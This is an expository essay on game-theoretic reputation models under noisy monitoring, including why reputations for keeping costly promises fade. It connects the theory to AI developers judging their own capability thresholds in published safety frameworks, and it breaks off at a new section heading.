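# Imperfect monitoring, deniable defection and the fading of reputations, with the case of AI capability thresholds

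## Reputation, noisy observation and capability thresholds: the background

In game theory, an actor's reputation is what other people believe about its hidden characteristics. People form these beliefs partly from what the actor has done before, and use them to predict what it will do next. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines reputation in roughly this way. Reputation is one of the main reasons to expect anyone to keep a burdensome promise that no court enforces, since a firm that cheats today may lose its customers tomorrow. But this argument assumes that customers can tell when the firm has cheated, and often they can't. A bad meal may come from a careless kitchen or a bad delivery of fish, and the restaurant can always blame the delivery. It is then unclear whether people can trust a good record when the actor could have passed off any breach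 as an honest mistake.

Several companies that build advanced AI systems have promised to take expensive precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough, and they themselves judge when that has happened. Economists developed the relevant theory of reputation for ordinary firms, and most of it can be understood through one small game.

### The promise game

A firm has promised careful work and either keeps or breaks that promise. A customer decides, before seeing which, whether to trust the firm (by buying its expensive product, say) or to distrust it and buy the cheap one. In each cell below, the first number is the firm's payoff and the second is the customer's.

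| | Customer trusts | Customer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm breaks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These payoffs are standard. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) use them in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, and Mailath (2007) uses them in *Reputation Effects*, where he tells the story of the firm and its customers.

If the firm and the customer meet only once, breaking the promise gives the firm one unit more whatever the customer does (3 instead of 2 if the customer trusts, 1 instead of 0 if not). A customer who works this out expects a breach and chooses distrust, which then gives the customer 1 where trust would give 0. Break/distrust is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. Both are worse off than they would be under keep/trust.

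If the customer thinks the firm will keep its promise with probability x, trust is worth 3x to her and distrust 1 + x, so she trusts whenever x is above one half. If the firm could publicly commit before she chose, it would therefore commit to keeping its promise, and would earn 2. Economists call this the firm's Stackelberg payoff, after an early student of games in which one side moves first. But the firm has no way to make such a commitment.

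### Why repetition is not enough

The firm is now a long-lived player that meets a new customer in every period. Each customer plays once and cares only about that purchase. The firm weighs the future by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a unit of profit next period is worth δ units now, and a patient firm has a δ close to 1. We multiply the discounted total by 1 − δ to turn it into an average, so that earning 2 in every period is worth exactly 2.

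Assume for now that monitoring is perfect, so every customer sees exactly what the firm did in the past. Suppose also that customers trust the firm until its first breach and never again. If the firm always keeps its promise, it earns 2 in every period. If it breaks the promise, it earns 3 once and 1 in each later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, where δ is the discount factor. The firm therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise when δ is one half or more.

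This falls short of a theory of reputation because the good outcome depends entirely on customers expecting it. If they never trust the firm, it has no reason to keep its promises, and their distrust is correct. Mailath notes that once δ reaches one half, every average payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in some equilibrium. The firm's record also carries no information. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the game after any history is identical to the game on the first day, so a long run of kept promises gives customers no reason to think the next is more likely to be kept.

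A known last period makes things worse, because the firm then has no future to protect and breaks its promise. Customers foresee this, so nothing the firm does in the second-to-last period can affect the last one, and it breaks its promise there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

### A small doubt about the firm's type

The solution was to make customers slightly unsure which type of firm they face. It may be a normal type, which has the payoffs in the table and keeps its promise only when that pays, or a commitment type, which always keeps its promise. The firm's reputation is then the probability customers assign to it being the commitment type.

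Customers revise that number by Bayes' rule. They multiply the old probability by the chance that a commitment type would have produced what they saw, then divide by the overall chance of seeing it. Suppose the firm starts with a reputation of 1 per cent, and customers think a normal firm would keep its promise half the time. One kept promise raises the reputation to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 per cent, and a second raises it to nearly 4 per cent. One observed breach reduces it to zero, because a commitment type never breaks a promise.

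Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt of this kind can have a large effect. They studied a chain store that faces a possible rival in each of a series of markets. Fighting a rival costs the store more than sharing the market, so reasoning backward from the last market implies that the store never fights and every rival enters. Reinhard Selten had called this conclusion a paradox. Kreps and Wilson let the rivals suspect that the store might like fighting. In their worked example, the suspicion starts at 10 per cent, and a rival gains half a unit by entering unopposed and loses half a unit if the store fights. With twenty markets, the first seventeen rivals stay out because they know that even a store that dislikes fighting would fight early on to keep the suspicion alive.

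Milgrom and Roberts independently reached much the same result and explained especially clearly why the doubt matters. If rivals were certain of the store's motives, they could watch it fight every earlier entrant and still expect it to give way to the next. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) extended the idea to cooperation between two long-lived players. One of them has a small chance of being a "tit-for-tat" player, who starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that depends on that chance but not on the length of the game, so both players cooperate in nearly every round of a long enough game.

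These results were about particular games, but Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a general one in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. If customers assign any positive probability to the commitment type, a normal firm that is patient enough earns at least close to its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium. In the promise game, it earns at least close to 2, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which customers never trust it.

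The proof starts from the normal firm's option to imitate the commitment type, which means that its payoff in any equilibrium is at least what imitation would bring. A customer distrusts the firm only when she thinks the probability that it will keep its promise is one half or less. If the firm then keeps its promise, Bayes' rule at least doubles its reputation. Starting from 1 per cent, six such increases bring the reputation to at least 64 per cent, and from then on every customer trusts the firm. An imitating firm therefore meets distrust in at most six periods. Even if all six come at the start, when they reduce its payoff most, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 when δ is 0.99. A much lower initial reputation adds only a few periods of distrust, with a maximum of nineteen when it starts at one in a million.

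The theorem holds only if customers think the firm might be a type that keeps its promises; the firm gains nothing if they only suspect it might be a type that always cheats. Customers must also be able to see the firm's conduct even while they distrust it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a variant in which a distrustful customer doesn't buy, so the firm never gets to do the careful work that would change anyone's mind. That game has equilibria in which the firm earns nothing, however patient it is.

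A subtler limit is that the theorem sets a minimum for the firm's payoff but restricts its behaviour much less. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient player must take the promised action when customers see everything it does. With the payoffs above, their formula implies that the firm must keep its promise at least one third of the time, with earlier periods counting for more. So there are equilibria in which a very patient firm breaks about two promises in three and still earns an average payoff of about 2. This is possible because customers are willing to trust a firm that has an even chance of keeping its promise. In some periods the firm keeps its promise with probability one half and customers trust it, and in the rest it breaks its promise and customers expect it to. A high return on reputation is therefore weak evidence that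 the firm behaves well.

### When customers see only a signal

Everything so far assumed that customers can see a breach. Under imperfect public monitoring, they all see the same noisy signal of the firm's conduct instead of the conduct itself. A good signal appears with probability p if the firm kept its promise and with a lower probability q if it broke it. Perfect monitoring is the extreme case, with p = 1 and q = 0. The smaller the gap p − q, the less customers learn from the signal.

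If p is two thirds and q is one third, an honest firm gets a bad signal one time in three, and a cheating firm gets a good one just as often. With these values, if customers expect a normal firm to cheat, a good signal raises a reputation of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a bad signal lowers it to about half a per cent. No signal can bring it to zero. Defection is therefore deniable, because outsiders cannot tell any single breach from bad luck. If customers instead expect a normal firm to keep its promise just as the commitment type does, they learn nothing from either signal about which type they face.

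Noise does serious damage when customers are sure of the firm's type and only the threat of losing their trust keeps it honest. When the signals are informative enough (2p greater than 1 + q), Cripps and colleagues put the best average payoff a patient firm can reach at 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, this is 1.75. It falls short of 2 because customers must sometimes withdraw their trust after a bad signal even though the firm did nothing wrong. With p at two thirds and q at one third, the only equilibrium outcome is break/distrust in every period, however patient the firm is.

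Customers' uncertainty about the firm's type helps the firm even when signals are this poor. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends Fudenberg and Levine's earlier bound to noisy observation, provided the signals are informative enough to distinguish the firm's possible behaviors. In the promise game, this only requires that p and q differ. The argument is again imitation, though the proof is much harder. While customers expect a normal firm to cheat, an imitating firm produces good signals more often than they expect, and over time they come to believe that it is the commitment type, or at least that it will act like one. This may take many periods, but the number does not depend on δ, so the wait matters little to a sufficiently patient firm. It earns close to 2 on average, even with signals so poor that the threat of punishment alone would have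 earned it only 1.

The firm needs considerable patience, however. Mailath and Samuelson's explicit formula for the guaranteed payoff gives a slightly looser bound than the counting argument above. With an initial reputation of 1 per cent and δ at 0.99, the guaranteed payoff is 1.87 under perfect monitoring but only 0.37 under the two-thirds, one-third signal. The lower guarantee is useless, since the firm can secure 1 by breaking every promise. Under the noisy signal, the guarantee does not recover to 1.84 until δ rises to 0.999. To get the same guarantee as under perfect monitoring, the noisily observed firm has to discount the future about one-twelfth as much.

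The bound also describes an average that the firm expects on the first day, and does not imply that the reputation lasts. When observation is noisy, a reputation for acting against the firm's immediate interest eventually fades.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches one is supposed to trigger tighter security, further safeguards or a halt. The most common thresholds concern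 biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The developer makes the threshold decision, the ruling on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and would also bear the cost of the safeguards. All twelve frameworks contain some provision for accountability, but each company tests its own model against thresholds it wrote. Regulation has so far left this arrangement largely in place. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their own thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise has its signatories define their own risk tiers, though the tiers must be measurable.

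## Why reputations fade when conduct is seen through noise

A share tipster with good private information is still sometimes wrong, so a dishonest tipster can buy a share, praise it, sell at the higher price and blame the later fall on bad luck. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, studied insiders and "gurus" in this position. They found that noise in private information lets opportunists manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

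The public does get closer to the truth, however. Mailath notes that the opportunist in their model eventually reveals his type in every Markov perfect equilibrium, where people respond to the past only through his current reputation. The two findings are compatible because a belief can keep approaching certainty without reaching it.

Cripps and colleagues published a theorem in 2004 showing that reputations fade in every Nash equilibrium of a wide class of games. This result is the main theoretical reason to doubt that a reputation for keeping burdensome promises can last when outsiders see conduct only through noise.

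### What the theorem requires

In the noisy version of the promise game, the theorem needs three conditions.

Every signal must be possible after every action, so p and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1, and no signal can prove a breach.

The signals must also distinguish the firm's actions, as with the earlier payoff bound, so that a long enough record would reveal any action the firm always took. Here this only requires p and q to differ. With more actions and signals, the actions' lists of signal probabilities must be linearly independent, so that two different mixtures of actions never produce the same signal frequencies.

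Finally, customers must have a single best reply to the promised action, and the firm must prefer a different action when they give that reply. The promise game meets this condition because customers who are sure the firm will keep its promise choose to trust it, and a normal firm that they trust would rather break its promise.

Under these conditions, a normal firm's reputation converges to zero with probability one in every Nash equilibrium. This holds however patient the firm is (for any discount factor below 1) and however strong its initial reputation, short of certainty.

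Requiring a single best reply excludes the case where the commitment type keeps its promise exactly half of the time, which leaves customers indifferent between trust and distrust. For this case, Cripps and colleagues describe equilibria in which customers trust more often after good signals, by just enough to make a normal firm indifferent between keeping and breaking its promise. The normal firm can then keep its promise half of the time forever, as the commitment type does, so customers never find out which type they face.

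Nothing better than this can last. Customers strictly prefer to trust a firm that keeps its promise 51 per cent of the time, so a reputation for doing so fades as surely as one for perfect honesty. The 51 per cent reputation is the one a firm would most like to have, because customers would trust the firm while it broke nearly half of its promises, and it would earn almost 2.5 on average.

### Why a reputation cannot settle above zero

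When customers look only at a firm's current reputation, a normal firm must break its promise with some probability in every period. Suppose customers expected even a normal firm to keep its promise today. Today's signal would not change the firm's reputation, so tomorrow's customer would behave the same way after a bad signal as after a good one. The firm would then lose nothing by breaking its promise, so it would break it. Reputation therefore gives a normal firm a reason to keep its promise only while customers suspect that a normal firm might break it. Because a normal firm does break it with some probability, customers never stop receiving evidence about the firm's type.

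The full proof lets customers respond to the whole history of signals. Write r for the firm's reputation and k for the probability, in customers' eyes, that a normal firm will keep its promise in the current period. By Bayes' rule, a good signal raises the reputation by

r(1 − r)(1 − k)(p − q) / (overall chance of a good signal)

and a bad signal lowers it by the same numerator divided by the overall chance of a bad signal.

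Customers' beliefs must eventually settle. Their best forecast of tomorrow's reputation is today's reputation, because if they could predict a rise they would already have raised it. This makes reputation a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. The steps in the formula must therefore shrink to zero. Since p − q is fixed, r(1 − r)(1 − k) must go to zero, so either r goes to 0 or 1, or k goes to 1.

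A normal firm's reputation, r, cannot go to 1. When the firm is normal, the expected value of the odds r/(1 − r) stays the same from one period to the next. The chance that the odds ever rise a hundredfold is therefore at most one in a hundred, and the chance that they rise without limit is zero.

Suppose r settles somewhere between 0 and 1. Customers must by then expect a normal firm to keep its promise almost always, so they trust it and expect to go on trusting it. The firm can work this out because it sees the same signals, and it knows that one more bad signal will hardly change their minds. If δ is 0.99 and trust is secure for the next 530 periods, the firm gains by breaking its promise now, even if it loses all trust once those periods end, because the whole loss, discounted to today, is less than the one unit it gains.

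So the normal firm breaks its promise, which contradicts what customers believed. In equilibrium, customers can't be wrong about how a normal firm behaves, so r must go to zero. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives the intuition that the firm's breaches may be rare but never stop, and together they destroy its reputation.

### How long the fading can take

The theorem does not give the speed at which reputations fade, so a numerical example helps. Let p be 0.9 and q be 0.3, and suppose that a normal firm breaks its promise at a fixed rate that customers know. This illustration is not an equilibrium, because customers who knew that even a normal firm keeps its promise nine times in ten would trust it whatever its type, and a firm sure of their trust would always cheat.

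Suppose customers are initially 99 per cent sure that they face the commitment type, and a normal firm would cheat one time in ten. A normal firm produces a good signal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.84, compared with 0.9 for the commitment type. A normal firm is therefore only 1.6 times as likely as the commitment type to produce a bad signal (0.16 against 0.10). A bad signal reduces the odds that the firm is the commitment type from 99:1 to about 62:1, which lowers its reputation from 0.99 to about 0.984. A good signal raises the reputation to about 0.991. One breach raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.7, so it lowers the firm's reputation by about 0.4 percentage points on average.

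The logarithm of the odds makes it easy to calculate how long the reputation lasts, because each good signal adds a fixed 0.069 and each bad one subtracts 0.470. A normal firm produces an average of 84 good signals and 16 bad ones per hundred, so the log odds fall by an average of about 0.0172 per period. They start at 4.595, the logarithm of 99, and reach zero when customers think the two types equally likely. At that rate this takes about 266 periods, though the standard deviation is nearly 190.

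The average fall per period is the relative entropy between the two signal distributions, a standard measure of how fast one can tell from data which of two processes produced them. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (Dalkıran and Yüksel, 2016) says that Gossner used the same measure to derive payoff bounds for reputation games.

Repeating the calculation for other breach rates and signals, with p still at 0.9 and the reputation starting at 0.99, gives these results:

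| Chance of a good signal after a breach (q) | How often a normal firm cheats | Reputation after one bad signal | Average periods to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always | 0.934 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.3 | 10% of the time | 0.984 | 266 |
| 0.3 | 5% of the time | 0.987 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1% of the time | 0.989 | 23,400 |
| 0.8 | Always | 0.980 | 103 |
| 0.8 | 10% of the time | 0.989 | 8,500 |

When signals are fairly clear, constant cheating exposes the firm almost at once, but occasional cheating is much harder to detect. If the firm cheats rarely, the time to detection is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the breach rate, so halving the rate from 10 to 5 per cent makes detection take nearly four times as long. Noisier signals have a similar effect. With q at 0.8, a firm that cheats one time in ten produces an average of eleven bad signals per hundred, compared with ten for an honest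 firm. The cheating firm would break its promise about 850 times before customers thought it as likely as not to be the normal type.

How long this takes in practice depends on how often signals arrive. A restaurant may produce hundreds in a week. If outsiders learn something about a firm only once a quarter, even the 266-period wait lasts more than sixty years.

### Why a visible breach changes the result

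Under perfect monitoring, a reputation can last forever. Mailath gives an example in which customers think the firm may be normal, committed to keeping its promise, or committed to breaking it. They trust the firm until it first breaks its promise, and never trust it again after that. A normal firm keeps its promise in every period as long as δ is at least one half and customers initially think the firm is probably not committed to breaking its promise.

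Suppose the initial probabilities are 90 per cent for the normal type, 1 per cent for the type that always keeps its promise and 9 per cent for the cheat. The first kept promise rules out the cheat and raises the firm's reputation from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. It then stays there for ever, because the two remaining types behave identically. Customers are right to trust the firm, even though it is almost certainly the normal type.

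Noise makes this arrangement unsustainable. A breach no longer reveals the firm's type, and customers who permanently withdrew their trust after one bad signal would soon punish a firm that had done nothing wrong.

The possibility that a bad signal has an innocent explanation harms reputations more than a low chance of detection does. Suppose an honest firm always produces a good signal, so p is 1, but four breaches in five also produce one, so q is 0.8. The theorem no longer applies, because a bad signal proves a breach. Customers can stop trusting a firm permanently after its first bad signal without any risk of punishing an honest one, and this is enough to keep a normal firm honest in every period if δ is at least five sixths. If p falls to 0.9 while q stays at 0.8, honest firms sometimes produce bad signals too, and a normal firm's reputation must fade however patient it is.

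Some reputations fade even when customers see every action. Cripps and colleagues consider a commitment type that keeps its promise three times in four. A single breach is consistent with this type, so customers learn only a little from it about which type they face, and the theorem applies even under perfect monitoring. With such monitoring, a firm can have a permanent reputation for never cheating, but not one for cheating only a quarter of the time.

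### How a firm can earn nearly 2 and still lose its reputation

The theorem is consistent with the earlier bound, which guarantees a patient firm an average payoff close to 2 even when customers see only noisy signals, because the two results hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial reputation and then consider a firm that is patient enough. The patience they require approaches 1 as the reputation approaches 0. Cripps and colleagues fix both the firm's patience and its initial reputation, and let time pass. The reputation eventually falls so low that the firm is no longer patient enough for the bound to apply to its payoffs from then on.

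The bound also applies to an average payoff that gives most of its weight to early periods. Wolitzky points out that roughly the first 1/(1 − δ) periods determine this average. When δ is 0.99, the first 266 periods carry 93 per cent of the weight. A firm that earned 2 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one would average about 1.93, so the eventual loss of its reputation barely lowers its payoff as valued on the first day.

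Later customers do much worse, because customers get 3 under keep/trust and only 1 under break/distrust. They would therefore care about their place in the queue, as Cripps and colleagues observe. Cripps and colleagues also argue for looking at the long run because an analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is. A guarantee that runs from the first day is of limited use to an analyst who may have started watching partway through.

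A normal firm could keep its reputation by imitating the commitment type for ever, which guarantees it an average payoff of nearly 2. But Mailath explains that the firm can do better by cheating occasionally and earning 3 while customers trust it. The firm therefore prefers to use up its reputation.

### What customers learn, and how they then behave

The theorem concerns a normal firm that customers had mistaken for a committed one. Its reputation goes to 0 because customers learn that it is normal. Under the same conditions, a committed firm's reputation goes to 1, though this can be just as slow. In the example with q at 0.3 and a normal firm that cheats one time in ten, a committed firm's reputation takes about 300 periods to rise from even odds to 99 per cent.

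The theorem is therefore encouraging about what outsiders eventually learn, but they may have to wait a long time to learn it. Two recent models of other relationships have similar results. In *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), voters watch politicians through noisy signals, and every officeholder either eventually loses the post or has his type revealed in the limit. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) models experts of uncertain ability who may withhold advice to protect their reputations. If outside reports on their routine work keep arriving, however rarely, the public's belief converges to their true ability, but the expected delay before they are willing to give advice can be arbitrarily long.

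Cripps and colleagues prove that once customers have learned that the firm is normal, play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone knew the firm's type from the start. Some trust can survive in that equilibrium. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.3, the threat of losing trust after bad signals can still give a patient firm as much as 1.83 on average. Raising q to 0.8 lowers the maximum to 1, which is what the firm earns under break/distrust. Very noisy signals therefore make a false reputation last much longer, but they also leave the firm and its customers with no way to sustain trust after it ends.

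Even with clearer signals, trust may collapse completely. Cripps and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists in which a normal firm and its customers almost certainly end up playing break/distrust in every period. (The proof assumes a form of continuity in the firm's equilibrium payoffs, an assumption they suspect is unnecessary.) If the firm is patient, the same equilibrium begins with a long stretch of play close to keep/trust, so an observer who saw only the early years would have no reason to expect the collapse.

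The decline may not be smooth either. A firm with a poor reputation can have a lucky run of good signals, which strengthens customers' belief that it is committed and may make its reputation worth protecting again. Such recoveries become less likely as the reputation falls, but they make it harder to tell from a recent improvement whether a firm has changed its conduct.

### When the firm cannot tell what its observers believe

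The proof above relied on the firm knowing its own reputation. The firm saw every signal its customers saw, so it could tell when their beliefs had almost stopped changing and cheating had become safe. But many real observers have private information. A business partner, for instance, may use its own output, which nobody else can see, to interpret market prices.

*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2007) extends the result to this case. It also allows the observer to be a single long-lived player, who may accept a loss today for the sake of the future. Reputations still fade, even though the firm might not know when it can cheat with little harm to its reputation. This uncertainty might seem enough to keep it honest, but it isn't.

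It isn't enough in the long run, as long as the firm receives informative signals about the observer's actions. If the observer's private information leads him to trust the firm steadily, his actions reflect that trust, and the firm gradually becomes convinced of it. If the information has no lasting effect on his actions, the firm doesn't need to know it. Either way, the firm eventually becomes confident enough of his trust to exploit it, and the earlier contradiction returns. The result also holds when there is no public signal and each side receives only a private one.

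The argument depends on the firm discounting the future, as Cripps and colleagues note in the same paper. If the firm gave the distant future as much weight as the present, a tiny change in the observer's beliefs could still matter, because it might have large effects on behaviour much later.

The second paper also shows that, for any given game and any small positive number ε, there is a date after which a normal firm's reputation stays below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε, whichever equilibrium the players are in. The original theorem left open the possibility that some equilibria preserve a reputation for a thousand periods, others for a million, and so on without limit. If no single date worked for all equilibria, one could find a sequence of equilibria with ever longer-lasting reputations, and its limit would be an equilibrium with a permanent one, which the theorem rules out.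 This proves that the date exists but gives no way to calculate it.

The same reasoning applies to games that end after a known number of periods, if that number is large enough. In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store example, where rivals saw every fight, the store's reputation kept them out until close to the end. But with noisy signals and discounting, the reputation in a sufficiently long game is very likely to be gone by a date that doesn't depend on when the game ends.

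All these results assume that the firm's type never changes and that observers never lose their records. Cripps and colleagues concluded from their theorem that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing observers' uncertainty, such as a change of owner that they cannot see.

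## When reputations last despite noise

Mailath and Samuelson survey several kinds of model in which the fading theorem does not apply and a reputation can last. In some, the firm may change without anyone noticing, and in others customers see only a little of its history or misread what they see.

### A firm that can change without notice

Suppose that each period there is a 2 per cent chance that a new firm takes over the business. Customers don't notice, and one new firm in ten is the commitment type. After each signal, customers apply Bayes' rule as before to get a reputation r. They then allow for a possible change of owner, which makes the reputation 0.98r + 0.02 × 0.1. This would be 0.002 even if r were zero, so the reputation can never fall below 0.2 per cent.

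If p is again 0.9 and q is 0.3, and customers expect a normal firm to cheat, each bad signal divides by seven the odds that the firm is committed. Without replacement, ten bad signals in a row would reduce a reputation of 50 per cent to about four in a billion, and the firm would need eighteen good signals to recover. With replacement, the same ten signals leave the reputation just above 0.2 per cent. Six good signals then raise it to about two thirds, and customers trust the firm again.

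The proof of the fading theorem relied on customers' best forecast of tomorrow's reputation being today's reputation. This is no longer true because the firm may be replaced, which pulls the forecast towards 10 per cent, the share of committed firms among newcomers. If the reputation is 1 per cent today, customers expect it to be 1.18 per cent tomorrow, and if it is 50 per cent, they expect 49.2 per cent.

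A reputation of 0.2 per cent is still very low, and only a patient firm would find it worth rebuilding. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, derived a minimum for a normal firm's average payoff that holds after any history, however bad. Applying their formula to the promise game, with the same signals and the same share of committed newcomers, gives these minimums:

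| Chance of replacement per period | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.30 | 1.85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.90 |

Frequent replacement lowers the guarantee because past signals then reveal little about the current owner. Very rare replacement also lowers it, because the reputation can fall further. But the guarantee depends on the logarithm of that lowest reputation, so for a patient firm it falls only slightly. With δ at 0.999, the guarantee stays above 1, the payoff the firm can get by always cheating, until replacement is about as rare as one in 10⁴⁸. With δ at 0.99, it is below 1 when replacement is as rare as one in 10,000.

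A high payoff doesn't imply good conduct here either. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan 2001) models governments that betray the public erratically and regain its trust only gradually. Mailath and Samuelson adapt the model to the promise game, with customers who see every action. Permanent distrust can't be sustained in this game because customers can't see when a firm has been replaced. If a firm keeps its promise just after a breach, customers conclude that a committed firm has taken over, so a normal firm could cheat and then recover at once by keeping its promise.

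In this equilibrium, each kept promise roughly doubles a low reputation. Until a firm's reputation passes one half, customers face an even chance of a breach in every period. After that, a normal firm is certain to cheat. With the replacement rates above, a firm must keep eight promises in a row to raise its reputation from 0.2 per cent to 89 per cent, and a single breach returns it to 0.2 per cent.

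Replacement can support steadier behaviour when customers worry about incompetence. In Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 model, an inept firm always does careless work, while a normal firm can choose whether to take care. Customers respond only to the firm's current reputation for competence, and pay what they expect its work to be worth. Without replacement, they would eventually become so sure that a normal firm was competent that a bad outcome would barely move the price, and the firm would stop taking care.

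If customers can't see when a firm's owner is replaced, they can't become that sure of the firm. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and has probability 0.9 with careful work and 0.3 with careless work. If 2 per cent of firms change hands each period and half the new owners are inept, customers can be at most 99 per cent sure that a firm is competent. Even at 99 per cent, the next price is about 0.04 lower after a bad outcome than after a good one. If careful work costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm takes care in every period.

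All these models assume that customers don't notice a change of owner. If they did, they would judge each owner afresh, and the reputation of any normal owner who stayed long enough would fade. Companies usually announce new owners and chief executives, so the assumption fits a quiet change in management's priorities better than a sale.

The models with a commitment type also need a supply of new firms that keep their promises whatever the temptation. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, doubts that such firms exist and assumes that every seller is tempted to cheat and that sellers differ only in what honest work costs them. In the best equilibrium for a patient seller, uncertainty about this cost still benefits every type except the one with the lowest cost. But the model also has equilibria in which sellers earn no more than they would without any trust. In the promise game, the possibility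 of a committed type would rule these equilibria out.

A committed firm might be more plausible if it didn't have to do the same thing every time. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), an honest firm sees its current costs, announces what it will do and then does it. If there is a small chance in each period that only one action is available to the firm, and any action could be the one, a patient firm earns nearly as much as if it could make a binding commitment suited to each period's costs. But if the firm can always choose freely, there are equilibria in which customers treat a promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty, so honest firms promise only low quality.

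### Customers who see only part of the record

Mailath and Samuelson present a simple case of a model by Qingmin Liu, in which each customer sees perfectly what the firm did in the previous period, but nothing earlier. She trusts the firm if it kept its last promise. If it broke that promise, she knows the firm is normal, but the next customer may not.

A normal firm with δ above one half can then follow a cycle indefinitely. After keeping a promise it breaks the next one, and after breaking one it keeps the next with probability one half. Over time it keeps one promise in three, which is also the minimum that Li and Pei's formula gave for a patient firm. If customers initially think that half of all firms are committed, a kept promise raises that to about 75 per cent in the long run, so they are right to trust a firm with a good record. But whenever that firm is normal, it cheats them. (This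 simple version needs at least half of firms to be committed; Liu's general model does not.)

Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied longer records, in which customers see the last K periods. A normal firm builds up K good entries in a row and then immediately cheats. If K is large enough, a patient firm's average payoff is close to its Stackelberg payoff after every history. Its reputation keeps recovering because customers can no longer see old breaches.

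Hiding information can also improve a firm's conduct. Mehmet Ekmekci designed a system in which a ratings agency sees the noisy signals and publishes one of a finite number of ratings. Customers see only the latest rating. A good rating means they should trust the firm, and a bad one means they should withhold trust for a while as punishment. In the equilibrium that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a normal firm keeps its promise whenever it is not under punishment, and punishments are rare. Customers who see a good rating can't tell whether the firm is committed or is a normal firm in good standing, so they remain uncertain indefinitely.

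This result requires some chance that the firm is committed. If everyone knew that the firm was normal, the agency could not raise the firm's payoff above the ceiling under noisy monitoring, which is 1.83 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.3. With some chance that the firm is committed, a patient normal firm can earn close to 2 after every history.

Such a system would be hard to protect in practice. Each customer would like to see the signals behind a rating, and customers who pooled their experiences could reconstruct much of what the agency withheld. Ekmekci's result shows only that a good equilibrium exists, so customers and firms might settle on a worse one.

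*Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) models people who interact once when young and once when old. A single mark of stigma is the only link between the two interactions. Even this minimal record can give the young a reason to behave well, but a system that clears marks to appear forgiving may remove that reason.

Customers may also have the full record and draw the wrong conclusions from it. In a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson, customers assume that a normal firm keeps its promises at a constant rate, and they estimate its average rate correctly. But the firm watches its record and keeps just enough promises to stop customers from withdrawing their trust. Customers never learn its type, and a very patient firm earns close to 2.5. The firm would find this hard to sustain if customers looked at when breaches happened, because it cheats only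 when its record is good enough for them to keep trusting it after another breach.

### An observer as patient as the firm

A long-term business partner has more reason than a one-time customer to study a firm's conduct, but the firm's reputation still fades if the partner's view of that conduct is noisy. A one-time customer who expects the firm to keep its promise trusts it, whereas a long-term partner with the same expectation might refuse because she fears that trusting the firm would provoke a punishment later.

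Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, found that noise can remove this obstacle. In their model, the two players are equally patient. The observer sees the firm's actions perfectly, but the firm sees only noisy signals of hers. Since any signal can follow any action, the firm sometimes responds as though she had done something else. Over time, she learns how it reacts to every signal, including any punishments it would impose. In some games, a patient firm can therefore secure the highest payoff that leaves the observer with at least what she could guarantee herself.

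The promise game is not one of them. The customer can guarantee herself 1 by always choosing distrust. The most the firm can earn while still leaving her that much is 2.67 on average, which it would get by breaking two promises in three while she always trusted it. A firm that always keeps its promise earns only 2. In the journal version, *Reputation in the long-run with imperfect monitoring* (2015), Atakan and Ekmekci prove that when the committed type earns less than this maximum, a patient firm's worst equilibrium gives it only the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. In the promise game that is 1, the firm's payoff from break/distrust.

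Their positive result also concerns payoffs rather than lasting uncertainty. It requires the observer to see exactly what the firm did, so it is of little use when a firm can pass off a breach as bad luck.

### Records that the firm can influence

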